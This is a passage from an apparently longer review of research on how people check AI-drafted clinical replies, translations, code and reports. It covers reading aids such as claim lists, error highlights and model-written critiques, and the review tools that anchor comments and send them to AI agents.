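A reviewer who sees a fault can fix it, leave it or discard the draft. Clinicians using live systems mostly discard drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In three of the live deployments, clinicians used only 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the second of these, the share later rose to 35.8%, after nurses had joined the group, but only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing.

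That is far below the 35–45% of faulty drafts that Biro's physicians sent untouched, which suggests that the simulation may overstate how readily doctors send drafts unchanged. The lower rate doesn't show that doctors catch the errors in the drafts they use, since they may ignore a draft only because it is too long or has the wrong tone.

The largest study of how much editing such drafts need is by Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, a group at Dartmouth. Its data consist of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, but 144,000 of these were for training models. The tests used three sets with 700 messages in all. No clinician edited a draft in these tests. Instead, a language model compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently, and the researchers calculated a score:

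$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{2M + A + D}$$

*M* is the content that the draft and the clinician's reply share, *A* is what the clinician would have to add to the draft, and *D* is what they would have to delete. A draft that needs no changes scores 1. The best commercial system, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt listing the themes of a good reply, scored 0.26 on a set of 100 partly synthetic messages. The researchers interpret this score as 26% less editing.

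When the researchers treated a different clinician's reply as the draft, it scored only 0.24, no better than the best model. Much of the editing must therefore reflect differences in judgment and style between doctors, so a high editing load can't be read as a high error rate.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that physicians may spend longer editing a reply than writing one, but the study left measuring the editing time to future work. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author of the study, guesses that drafts start to help substantially when doctors have to change less than 30% of the content. The savings look small in studies that have timed clinicians. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, though reviewing and editing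 might cancel that out. In one of the trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer.

Short deadlines also leave errors in place. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians had three minutes to edit a summary of a patient's hospital stay. Evaluators still perceived more invented details in the edited model summaries than in the edited physician summaries, although these details were not typically severe errors. The researchers acknowledge that the time limit may have increased the number of errors. None of these studies recorded how often a reviewer noticed an error and left it uncorrected, so the question marks in the signed notes are still the closest to direct evidence. A reviewer who sends the draft back to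 a model also has to read the new version, which adds to the work of objecting.

### Missing information

A reviewer can look for false statements by comparing each claim in the draft with a source. To look for omissions, the reviewer has to work out what the draft should contain, from the source or from experience, and then check for each item. This takes more work as the source or the draft gets longer, and there is no obvious point at which to stop.

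Identifying omissions takes judgment, because every summary leaves things out, mostly for good reason. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI systems that write clinical notes, shows how much the count depends on the auditor's criteria. Its targeted search for omissions produced 1,284 candidates, but only 6.1% survived verification, compared with 24.6% of the suspected fabrications. An earlier audit of five systems classed 76.3% of all errors as omissions. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which omissions were more common than hallucinations but less often dangerous. In that study, 16.7% of the omissions could have caused major harm, compared with 44% of the hallucinated sentences.

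*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) points out that Biro's physicians caught omissions and objective errors at roughly the same rate, about a quarter to a third of each. This is the only direct comparison here, and it doesn't support O'Kane and colleagues' claim that omissions are particularly hard for clinicians to spot. However, there were only four faulty drafts, so only a very large difference would have shown up.

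The dictated notes provide a second comparison. Based on Zhou and colleagues' counts, the transcriptionists corrected about 94% of wrong deletions and 95–96% of wrong insertions. With a recording to follow word by word, they caught missing words almost as often as added ones. However, a dropped word often leaves a broken sentence, which makes the omission easier to notice.

The evidence that omissions are harder to catch than other errors is stronger for AI reviewers than for people. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. Together the systems caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A developer who uses an AI reviewer to cover for human inattention should therefore not count on it to notice missing information.

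### The effect of length

None of these experiments varied the length of a text while keeping its errors the same, so they don't show how much length alone lowers the rate at which reviewers catch errors. Reviewers can miss errors in short texts too. The physicians in Biro's study missed most of the errors planted in replies to patients, which are short (the clinicians' own replies in the Dartmouth test sets averaged between 53 and 70 words).

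Zhou and colleagues compared notes of 59 to 1,911 words and found no correlation between a note's length and its errors per 100 words, either in the software's transcript or in the signed version. If the reviewers' attention had faded badly in the longer notes, the signed versions of those notes should have had higher error rates. But the average note had only about 500 words, and transcriptionists had done most of the correcting, so the result is weak evidence of how well one person would catch errors in a 7,000-word report.

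Longer texts are harder to clear of errors even if the reader's attention never fades. If a reviewer catches each error with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of catching all *k* errors in a text is

$$P(\text{all caught}) = p^k$$

If a text has six errors and each catch is independent, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors has a 26% chance of finding them all. A reviewer who catches a third, as Biro's physicians did, has about a one in 700 chance. But the catches are probably not independent, because a careful reader tends to be careful throughout. One of Biro's 20 physicians fixed all four faulty drafts, while only about one in 80 would be expected to if the catches were independent.

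## Claim lists, highlights and model-written critiques as reading aids

Before the reviewer reads a long response, software can split it into a list of single claims, highlight the passages most likely to be wrong, or write a critique as comments. A claim list leaves the reviewer to find the faults, highlights narrow the search, and a critique also gives reasons. As the software does more of the searching, the faults it misses have a greater effect on the result.

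### Claim lists

Decomposition means breaking a long text into short claims that a reader can judge one by one. Shi and colleagues use it in DxHF, their screen for comparing two responses. GPT-4 splits each sentence of both responses into claims and is instructed to use only words from the original. A sentence about an actor who wrote and directed two short films becomes one claim about writing them and another about directing them. A second model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for relevance to the user's question, and the screen shows less relevant claims in paler grey. The software then draws lines between claims with similar meanings in the two responses and labels each line with a keyword. When a reviewer points at a claim, the screen highlights its counterpart in the other response. The full text stays available, and the reviewer can fold the claims away.

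In the main test, 160 crowdworkers judged ten pairs of responses, five with DxHF and five as plain text. A choice counted as correct if it matched the preference recorded in a public dataset from Anthropic. Accuracy was 61.6% with plain text and 66.3% with DxHF. When the researchers left out people who were fully certain of their choices, the gain was 6.4 points. Each comparison took about 18 seconds longer with DxHF.

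Guessing would have given 50%, so even with the claim lists people did only moderately well. "Correct" meant agreeing with earlier annotators, who may have misread the responses. The texts were chat replies on everyday topics, and the study doesn't show how the screen would work on a specialist report of several thousand words.

Before testing people, Shi and colleagues simulated annotators on 50 pairs. A language model scored the helpfulness of each whole response, or of its separate claims, and a formula turned the scores into choices:

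$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{\beta s(A)}}{e^{\beta s(A)} + e^{\beta s(B)}}$$

Here *s* is the score of a response and *β* sets how consistently the simulated annotator picks the higher-scoring response. At *β* = 0 the annotator picks at random. Decomposition with relevance scores and links gave the most accurate choices at every *β*, though the gain levelled off above *β* = 3.

Some of this advantage may come from adding the claims' scores together. The paper describes the scores as averages, but its formula sums them. Sums over 20 claims can differ between two responses by far more than single scores between 0 and 1 can. A larger difference has the same effect in the formula as a larger *β*, so the simulated annotator would seem more careful only because more scores were added.

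A further 36 people tried the full screen, a version without links and a version without fading. They rated the full screen the most useful, but they made 72, 71 and 68 correct choices out of 108 with the three versions respectively (66.7%, 65.7% and 63%), and these differences are too small to show which feature helps.

One participant in the larger study warned that people might analyse the claims without reading the full text. The researchers accept this risk and consider the screen unsuitable for judging tone or coherence. In a later comparison of six feedback interfaces, Shi notes that the screen also records only which response the reviewer prefers. A reviewer who wants a response corrected still has to write a comment or edit it.

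### Highlights of likely errors

Highlighting software estimates which words are likely to be wrong and colours them. The most careful tests come from translation, where professionals routinely correct machine output. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, worked with 42 professional translators, 24 of whom took part in the main experiment. They corrected medical abstracts and social media posts that a model had translated from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers divided them among four conditions:

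- no highlights
- highlights from a model trained on human error marks
- highlights where the translation model itself was uncertain
- highlights on words that at least two of three other professionals had changed.

None of the highlights made the translators consistently faster. On the medical texts, two thirds of the translators who had highlights worked more slowly with them than without, some taking twice as long. On the social media posts, two thirds worked faster with highlights, some three times as fast. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators spend time checking terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can quickly fix a highlighted slip of style.

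The effect of highlights on editing differed by language. Translators into Italian changed more than twice as much text with highlights as without, while translators into Dutch changed a third less. The researchers suspect a cultural difference, but with three translators per condition in each language, personal habits could also have contributed.

The researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as negated statements and altered numbers. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of these errors than translators without. Yet most of those with highlights said the highlights had not helped them find anything they would otherwise have missed, and some called the colours a distraction. These translators dismissed an aid that had apparently helped them, and physicians in Biro's experiment trusted drafts whose errors they missed, so reviewers' opinions are a poor guide to whether a draft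 is accurate or an aid helps.

Software can also mark the errors first and leave the reviewer to correct the marks. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) tried this with the Error Span Annotation scheme in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. A GPT-4-based system marked likely errors in German translations, favoring too many marks over too few. Professional translators could keep, change, delete or add marks before scoring.

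| Measure | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked errors per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Time per passage | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Average score out of 100 | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Agreement between annotators on scores (correlation) | 0.38 | 0.53 |

The saving per marked error is large mainly because the AI supplied most of the marks. The saving per passage was only six seconds. The higher agreement may not be an improvement, because two people who start from the same marks tend to reach similar scores even if the marks are wrong. The lower average score suggests that the marks influenced the translators' judgment. A GPT-4 translation system ranked first in the AI-assisted scores, as it did when the marking software worked alone, and Zouhar and colleagues warn of a bias towards systems built on the same model as the software.

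These passages averaged 18 words. For long responses, the closest equivalent is *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system that lists the doubtful points in a text in order of priority and explains how each might be wrong. A point can be a single word or a relation between two sentences, such as a conflict between dates. In the study, 18 people used the system to prepare AI-written background material for a teammate, and could check only five statements in each text. For comparison, they also did the task with a simpler screen that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

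People finished in 22 minutes on average with U-Lens and 29 with the labels. They used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on error-free statements with U-Lens, compared with 1.75 with the labels. Their verdicts on the statements they checked were not significantly more accurate with U-Lens (72.5% against 62.5%). U-Lens evidently helped people choose what to check, which matters in a report with hundreds of claims. The study had no condition without any aid, and its five-check limit meant that nobody was trying to remove every error from the text.

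### Critiques written by a model

A critic is a model that writes feedback on another model's output. Some systems pass this feedback directly to the model that wrote the text, but a critic can also help a human reviewer. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports an early success in which people who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who did not.

The best-known critic is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to review computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and explained each one in writing. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic, much as OpenAI had done with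 InstructGPT.

Each critique consists of comments attached to quoted passages. A longer critique finds more bugs but also invents more, so the researchers generated many versions and selected the one with the highest total:

$$\text{total} = r + \lambda n$$

Here *r* is the score from the reward model, *n* is the number of quoted passages, and *λ* sets how much the selection favours length. McAleese and colleagues could not say which value of *λ* would be best for people labelling training data.

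On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The human critics were contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each task. They fell short mostly because they made fewer comments, and sometimes because they did not know the software libraries involved.

The researchers also gave contractors the model's critique as a starting point. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. These teams of contractor and model wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, and caught about as many bugs as the critic alone while reporting fewer invented ones. The contractors mainly filtered the critic's list, which is useful if a reviewer can recognise a false objection but adds little protection against errors the critic missed.

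CriticGPT belongs to an older generation of models, and its test cases were short pieces of code. Newer tools review whole scientific papers. In Litvak's test with 100 planted errors, the worst system caught 30, the best caught 71, and all of them combined caught 93. Running several critics should therefore find more errors than running only the best one. But a reviewer would have to sort through every system's false alarms, which Litvak didn't count.

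Surveys suggest that researchers find such critiques useful. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and organisers in a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports on authors who received AI feedback on their own papers. One in ten respondents at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, said the feedback had found significant errors in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. At ICML, a machine learning conference, more than one in three said so. Over half of the authors found the feedback mostly or entirely factual, but many did not.

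Authors can judge well whether an objection to their own paper is sound, so these reports are fair evidence that the tools find real errors. They don't show how many errors the tools missed. Neither survey tested whether a human reviewer finds more errors in a long text with a critique than without one.

### Errors the aid does not flag

All three aids can lead a reviewer to neglect whatever the software has left unmarked. Suppose the aid flags a share *f* of the errors, and the reviewer catches flagged errors with probability *a* and unflagged ones with probability *u*. The overall share caught is

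$$c = fa + (1 - f)u$$

Suppose a text has ten errors and a reviewer catches 60% of them unaided. An aid flags seven, and the reviewer accepts 90% of those flags but reads the rest less attentively, catching only 30% of the unflagged errors. The overall share caught still rises to 72%, but the expected number of misses among the three unflagged errors rises from 1.2 to 2.1. An aid can therefore improve the total while making the errors it can't detect, such as omissions, more likely to reach the reader.

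Zouhar and colleagues tested *u* directly by repeating Kocmi's test with random words, but with AI marks on other parts of the text and none on the damage. Translators marked the damage more often than those without AI had (71% against 56%), but lowered their scores for it less often (76% against 86%). They were clearly still reading the unmarked text. They also grew warier of the AI after it missed the damage, accepting 73% of its marks in the next document, compared with 84% in the document before the miss.

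Between 47% and 79% of the text that Sarti's translators changed was outside the highlights, depending on the language and the type of highlight. Some translators said that after finding errors that weren't highlighted, they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence.

Both groups were professionals who had to go through every sentence, and random words are easier to spot than a plausible wrong number. People who only have to decide whether to believe an answer seem more susceptible. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that mark the facts an answer relies on, with 63 students who each checked ten answers. With highlights, the students took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62, and judged correct answers more accurately (84.5% against 78.8%) but wrong answers less accurately.

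Highlighting a model's uncertainty can also backfire. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw the words the model was less certain of in red, and agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no uncertainty information. Another group saw an uncertainty score for each reasoning step, and checked links and web pages less. Neither display made people's own answers reliably more accurate.

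A likely reason is that readers assume unhighlighted text has been checked. *SpanUQ* (2026), a study of software that highlights uncertain passages, warns about this assumption. Such software often looks for disagreement among several answers from the same model, so a false claim that the model repeats every time stays unhighlighted. *SpanUQ* therefore advises designers to avoid any display that implies someone has verified the unhighlighted text.

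In U-Lens, too, six of the 18 participants worried that following the suggested points broke up their reading or narrowed their attention, and one admitted not reading the unmarked text carefully. But 13 said the system had drawn their attention to details they would normally have taken for granted. The study didn't measure how many errors people overlooked in the unmarked text.

A critique can also influence the reviewer's overall verdict, an effect known as anchoring. In a trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish anchoring, and they may have agreed because they had all read the same sound objections.

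Using a second AI to check the critique may not solve the problem. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged many review comments on a paper in one conversation. Once it decided that a reviewer was discussing the wrong paper, it applied nearly the same reasoning to all of that reviewer's later comments.

### Designs that reduce over-reliance

One remedy is to give reviewers evidence and leave the verdict to them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on sentences from Gemini models' answers. The researchers built an assistant that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes relevant passages, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. Different groups of crowdworkers saw different parts of this output. The study focused on 280 sentences where the assistant had low confidence and was right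 only about 60% of the time.

Search results and quotations alone raised the crowdworkers' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the assistant's verdict was correct, people who saw only the evidence, not the verdict, were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the two groups did not differ significantly (64.0% against 61.5%). People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the assistant was correct, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, which largely cancelled out the gain.

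*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found the same pattern with answers drawn from documents. Both retrieved passages and AI-written explanations saved time compared with searching the whole document, but the explanations made people worse at detecting wrong answers. The paper suggests that the full document may still give the best accuracy for complicated checks.

The benefit of evidence may not last. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of crowdworkers, who were by then more practised, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them on the hard sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence score made them less accurate. An aid that suits new reviewers may need to change as they gain experience. The researchers also told participants which sentence to judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether evidence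 beside one sentence distracts them from the next.

Another design presents the case for each side. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), some of the 192 participants read arguments for both possible answers before questioning a model that was right 75% of the time. This improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In Jain's experiment, opposing arguments neither helped nor harmed. Recchia and colleagues also let people research a model's long answers online, and the participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Looking for evidence isn't enough to catch errors if people mainly notice what supports the answer they were given.

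Developers can also withhold the aid until the reviewer has finished a first reading. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which making an initial decision before seeing AI advice reduced over-reliance. None of the experiments described here tested this on long responses with the same person reading twice, but McAleese and colleagues did something similar with two people. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first annotator had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the second person found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second annotators gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The reviewers with critiques saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the comparison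 doesn't isolate the effect of reading a critique. It does show that running a critic after an unaided reading can uncover errors without influencing that reading.

### The briefing with each aid

Suppose the transport office has two drafts of the briefing on electric buses. If the second draft gives the correct saving of $12,000, DxHF could link it to the $20,000 in the first and make the conflict obvious. If both drafts give $20,000, the link would show only that they agree. The winter caveat would appear, as an unmatched claim, only if the second draft contains it. The history of the bus network would probably appear in pale grey, which would help show that the opening doesn't answer the question. But the fleet size of 80 buses is in the same passage and could be greyed out too.

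Highlighting software that compares the draft with the trial report should mark "$20,000". Software that looks only for disagreement among the model's answers may leave the figure unmarked if the model repeats it consistently. A check of the payback sentence alone would not flag the six years, but a system like U-Lens, which can mark relations between sentences, is more likely to. Highlights would not help with the missing caveat or the slow opening.

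A critic could comment on all four faults and explain that the payback period depends on the saving. It might also invent a fifth, such as a conflict with the term of the loan, which the reviewer can dismiss by looking up the loan. But if the critic omits the winter problem, its long and mostly sound list may lead the reviewer to think the briefing has no other faults.

A cautious reviewer would read the draft first and note any objections, then compare its figures with the matching passages of the trial report, and open the critique last. To look for omissions, the software could also split the trial report into claims and list those missing from the briefing. The list would include "The trial ran from May to September", but probably also dozens of details that the briefing was right to leave out.

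## How comments are attached to the text and sent to the model

A reviewer who spots the wrong savings figure in the briefing on electric buses can select "$20,000" and type a comment. The review software stores an anchor, which links the comment to that place in the text, and later includes the comment in a message to the model. Most of these tools come from software development, where people review plans, documents and code written by agents (models that carry out whole tasks, such as by searching and editing files). The makers describe how their tools work but report no tests of whether a particular feature leads to better revisions.

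### Ways to store an anchor

The simplest way to anchor a comment is by line number. In Orca's *Annotate AI Diff*, a screen for reviewing an agent's code, each comment belongs to one line. This works well for code because the lines are short. In a prose file, a whole paragraph often takes up a single line, so the model could use the line number to find the fourth paragraph of the briefing but not the figure in it.

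A character offset is more exact. The software stores where the selection begins and ends, counting characters from the start of the text. This works even when copyright prevents a tool from copying the text. But adding or deleting text before the selection makes the stored positions wrong. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, calls such anchors "very brittle" and recommends also recording which version of the text the reviewer saw.

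The software can instead store the selected words with a little of the text before and after them. The context matters because short selections often occur more than once. If the reviewer selects "20,000" without the dollar sign, the selection also matches part of "$120,000", the extra purchase price of a bus. If several places still match when the context is included, the W3C model treats the comment as referring to all of them. A program that followed this rule without any context, and replaced "20,000" with "12,000", would also change $120,000 to $112,000.

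Some editors give each paragraph or other block of text a permanent identifier. Revise's *Comments*, for example, attaches a comment using the block's identifier and the start and end positions inside the block. Changes elsewhere in the document then don't affect where the comment is attached. However, if a model returns a whole new text, the identifiers will be missing unless the software has the model copy them.

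| Anchor | Stored for the wrong figure | If the opening loses a paragraph | If the model rewords the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line number | Line 7 | Points to a later paragraph | Still points to the right paragraph |
| Character offset | Characters 2,914 to 2,921 | Points to later words | May point to the wrong words |
| Quote with context | "$20,000", between "saves about" and "per bus per year" | Still matches | Matches only if enough of the wording survives |
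| Block identifier | Block b7, characters 61 to 68 | Still matches | Right paragraph, perhaps the wrong words |

Tools also differ in where they keep the comments. *Review Comments*, Shirai's plugin for the note-taking program Obsidian, stores them in the text file. Special brackets mark the selected words, and the comment follows with its author, date and type. The comment moves with the text, and a model that opens the file reads it in place. But the model has to remove the brackets without damaging the text, and if it deletes the passage, it may delete the comment too.

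mdnote, which shows a document in a browser for review, keeps the notes in a separate file beside it. The text stays clean, but the software has to work out where each note belongs whenever the text changes.

### When the text changes

Storing several anchors for one comment gives the software more than one way to find the passage again. As csillag described in *Fuzzy Anchoring* (2013), the web annotation tool Hypothesis saved the selection's location in the structure of the page, its character offsets, and a quote with 32 characters of context on each side. It then tried four methods in order:

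1. Go to the stored location and check that the text there matches the quote.
2. Go to the character offsets and make the same check.
3. Search near the old position for text that resembles the context, and accept what lies between if it is similar enough to the quote.
4. Search for anything that resembles the quote alone.

The last two methods tolerate some rewording, but they can also attach a comment to the wrong words. After the model corrects the saving in the briefing from "$20,000" to "$12,000", a search for the text most similar to "$20,000" could move the comment to the purchase price, "$120,000". The price differs from "$20,000" by only one character, while the corrected saving differs by two.

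Many comments lose the passage they were attached to. Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2015), in *Quantifying Orphaned Annotations in Hypothes.is*, examined 20,953 comments and highlights on web pages. About 22% no longer matched any text on the live page, and only about 12% of those could be reattached using archived copies. The problem could be worse for AI responses, because a model can reword every sentence in one revision. But review software can easily keep every draft, which is what Aturban and colleagues wanted for web pages.

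A language model can also look for the passage by its meaning. *Magic Markup* (2024) takes this approach because older methods compare only the wording. *Codetations* (2025), a system for notes on code, moves notes to similar passages in a changed file only if the user confirms. Confirming takes time, but it stops the software from silently attaching a note to the wrong place.

Most tools keep a comment that they can't place in the text. Hypothesis' *What are Unanchored Annotations?* describes a separate list that shows each of these comments with its original quote struck through. Langfuse, a tool for inspecting model output, marks a comment as "detached" if the data has changed since the reviewer wrote it.

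Text quoted in a comment may be missing from the revision because of a correct edit or a mistake. If the comment quotes "$20,000" and asks for a different figure, the quote should be gone, but it would also be gone if the model had deleted the whole paragraph. The reviewer has to read the new text to find out which happened.

Anthropic's *Comments*, a feature for marking up documents that its model Claude has produced, avoids re-attaching comments to revised text. Once the reviewer sends the comments, they leave the document and appear beside the message. To object again, the reviewer comments on the new version. No comment can end up attached to the wrong passage, but the reviewer has to match the old requests to the new text.

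### Comments, deletions and labels

Plannotator is an open-source program for reviewing agents' plans and documents. Its *Add Annotations and Send Feedback* describes most kinds of feedback that current tools let a reviewer record. Reviewers can comment on a selected passage, mark it for deletion, give it a preset label such as a reminder about scope, or mark it "Looks good". They can also comment on the whole document.

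A deletion mark takes one click and shows exactly which words to remove, but not what information to keep, such as the size of the fleet in the briefing's slow opening. A preset label is just as quick but gives no details. The "Looks good" label helps preserve text because, without it, the model can't distinguish a passage the reviewer approved from one the reviewer never read.

The global comment is the natural place to point out the missing winter caveat, but the model then has to choose where to add it. A reviewer who wants it in a particular place can attach the comment to the nearest relevant sentence instead.

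Reviewers can also edit the text directly. Plannotator sends the agent these edits as a list of removed and added lines and identifies the ones the reviewer has already saved, so that the agent doesn't make them again.

### One comment at a time or a batch

In Anthropic's tool, saved comments stay above the message box until the reviewer sends them, one by one or together. Orca collects all the comments on a piece of code into one prompt. Antigravity, Google's platform for software agents, accepts comments while the agent keeps running. Google (2025) describes people leaving them on a plan, much as they would on a shared document.

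An early comment can stop an agent before it builds on a mistake, but the reviewer then has to reread the text after each revision. Sending three comments on the 1,500-word briefing separately means rereading 4,500 words, compared with 1,500 if they are sent together. The later comments may also refer to text that the model has already changed.

Comments can depend on each other, too. Suppose the reviewer first asks the model to start with the recommendation. The model moves the recommendation to the top, along with its main reason, the payback period of six years. When the reviewer then corrects the saving used to calculate that period, the error is in two places. A model that receives both comments together can recalculate the payback period before moving it. But it has to keep track of every request, which may be hard if there are dozens.

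### Three comments on the briefing

Suppose the reviewer comments on the wrong figure, the slow opening and the missing caveat, and sends all three together. Based on the format that Plannotator uses, the message to the model might look like this:

```
I have reviewed the briefing and have 3 pieces of feedback.

1. Feedback on line 7: "$20,000"
   The trial report gives $12,000 (page 12). Recalculate
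   everything that depends on this figure.

2. Feedback on lines 1-3: "The city's first buses ... 80 buses."
   Start with the recommendation. Cut the history, but keep
   the size of the fleet.

3. General feedback
   The trial ran from May to September. Say that it had no
   winter months and that cold shortens the batteries' range.
```

The software would send the whole quoted opening, shortened here. Nobody has commented on the payback period, but the first comment asks for it indirectly. A good revision would change these passages:

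| Passage | First draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 200 words of history, including the fleet of 80 buses | "The city should replace its 80 diesel buses only if it can cover part of the cost from other funds." |
| Fourth paragraph | Each bus saves $20,000 a year | Each bus saves $12,000 a year |
| Caveat | Nothing | "The trial had no winter months, and cold weather shortens the range of the batteries." |
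| Last section | The extra $120,000 comes back in six years, within the eight-year loan | It comes back in ten years. When the loan ends, savings will have covered $96,000 per bus, leaving $24,000 per bus, or $1.92 million for the fleet |

The model has also changed the recommendation, although none of the comments were about it. The draft recommended buying the buses, partly because they would pay for themselves before the loan ended. Without that reason, the model could attach a condition, as it does here, or still recommend the purchase and state the shortfall. The comments don't specify which, so the reviewer has to read the new recommendation as carefully as the old one.

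If the reviewer had only typed "fix the figure in the middle" into a chat, the message would not have clearly identified the figure. The intended one is in the fourth paragraph, about a third of the way through the briefing, and the actual middle might give the price of a charger or the range of a battery. "Figure" could also mean a chart. The message also leaves out the right number, where to find it, and whether to change anything else. A capable model might still succeed by checking every number against the trial report, but it would be guessing what the reviewer had seen.

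A chat message can be just as clear as an anchored comment if it identifies the passage, as in "Change the saving of $20,000 in the fourth paragraph to $12,000 and recalculate the payback period." An anchor saves the reviewer from describing the location, which becomes tedious over many comments, but the reviewer still has to write what should change.

### An experiment with anchored comments

*AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared anchored comments with chat in a controlled experiment, but the model commented on drafts and people revised them, rather than the reverse.

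One tool works inside Microsoft Word. A writer asks a question about the whole document, such as where the verb tenses disagree, and GPT-4o returns a list of comments, each quoting the words it refers to. The tool searches the document for those words and discards any comment whose quote doesn't occur there. If the words occur more than once, the tool widens the selection from the word to the sentence, then to the paragraph, until only one place matches.

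In the experiment, 22 university students revised sample essays from the ACT, an American college admissions test. With each type of feedback, they worked on improving the language of one essay and the structure of another, spending up to eight minutes on each.

| Measure | Chat | Anchored comments |
|---|---|---|
| Words per paste, language task | 199 | 35 |
| Words per paste, structure task | 186 | 69 |
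| Share of the essay changed, language task | 22.5% | 6.8% |
| Mental demand, out of 100 | 51.8 | 80.7 |
| Effort, out of 100 | 41.4 | 73.0 |

On the structure task, the share of the essay that students changed did not differ significantly between the two types of feedback. With anchored comments, students felt more in control and more like the main contributor, but they found the work much harder. One student described pasting in the whole revised essay from the chat after a quick read. Lou and colleagues say the revisions were similar in quality but report no scores, so it is unclear whether the smaller changes fixed as many problems.

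Only part of this applies to people reviewing a model's text. The software's method of finding the right passage should work whoever writes the comment. But the smaller changes came from students who, with chat, could paste in a finished rewrite instead of making their own corrections. A model that receives comments doesn't have that option, so the result doesn't show that it would make smaller changes too. The researchers also built a function that lets people select a passage and discuss it with the model, which is much closer to reviewing an AI response, but they switched it off for the experiment to keep the two types of feedback distinct.

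The study is more relevant to the second reading, when reviewers decide whether to accept what a model has written. The students seem to have thought harder about many small suggestions than about one long rewrite. Reviewers may also think harder about a revision if it appears as a series of separate changes.

### Comparing versions

Plannotator saves every version of a plan that an agent submits. When a new version arrives, reviewers can view it as a formatted document with the added, removed and modified blocks marked, or as a plain list of added and removed lines. They can comment on the changed blocks and open earlier versions.

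Such a comparison is a quick way to check uptake and preservation. If the model changed the charger's price without being asked, the change will be marked. Failed propagation is harder to see. If the model corrects the saving but leaves "six years" in the last section, that sentence won't be marked, and a reviewer who reads only the changes will miss it.

A comparison also helps less when the model rewords sentences that needed no change, because almost every line then counts as modified and the reviewer might as well reread the whole text.

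### Approval or another revision

The reviewer also has to tell the agent whether to revise the text or go ahead. Plannotator offers four choices:

| Decision | Effect |
|---|---|
| Send Feedback | The agent should revise the text |
| Approve with Notes | The agent can go ahead, and receives suggestions for the next step |
| Approve | The agent can go ahead |
| Close | The review ends without feedback |

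"Approve with Notes" saves a round when the remaining objections are minor. Some agents can't receive notes with an approval, so Plannotator shows a warning before it discards any. In one common set-up, closing the window without deciding can let the agent proceed, because "Close" and "Approve" both return an empty result and the program that started the review continues in either case. Developers can prevent this by choosing a setting that counts only an explicit approval.

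Antigravity has a similar checkpoint. In Google's tutorial, the agent writes an implementation plan when asked, and the user reads it and presses "Proceed". Users can instead choose the "Always Proceed" policy, which lets the agent continue without waiting for their review.

In *Chopin*, a research prototype from GitHub's research group, Cieślak and Appleton (2026) argue that a yes-or-no choice is too crude for a 3,000-word plan. They write that most tools make readers hold many separate objections in their heads and then put them all into one chat box. Shi and colleagues describe the same strain on memory. Cieślak and Appleton suggest a separate conversation for each open question in the plan. But separate conversations can produce conflicting answers, and someone still has to decide when the whole plan is good enough.

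### Replies and resolved comments

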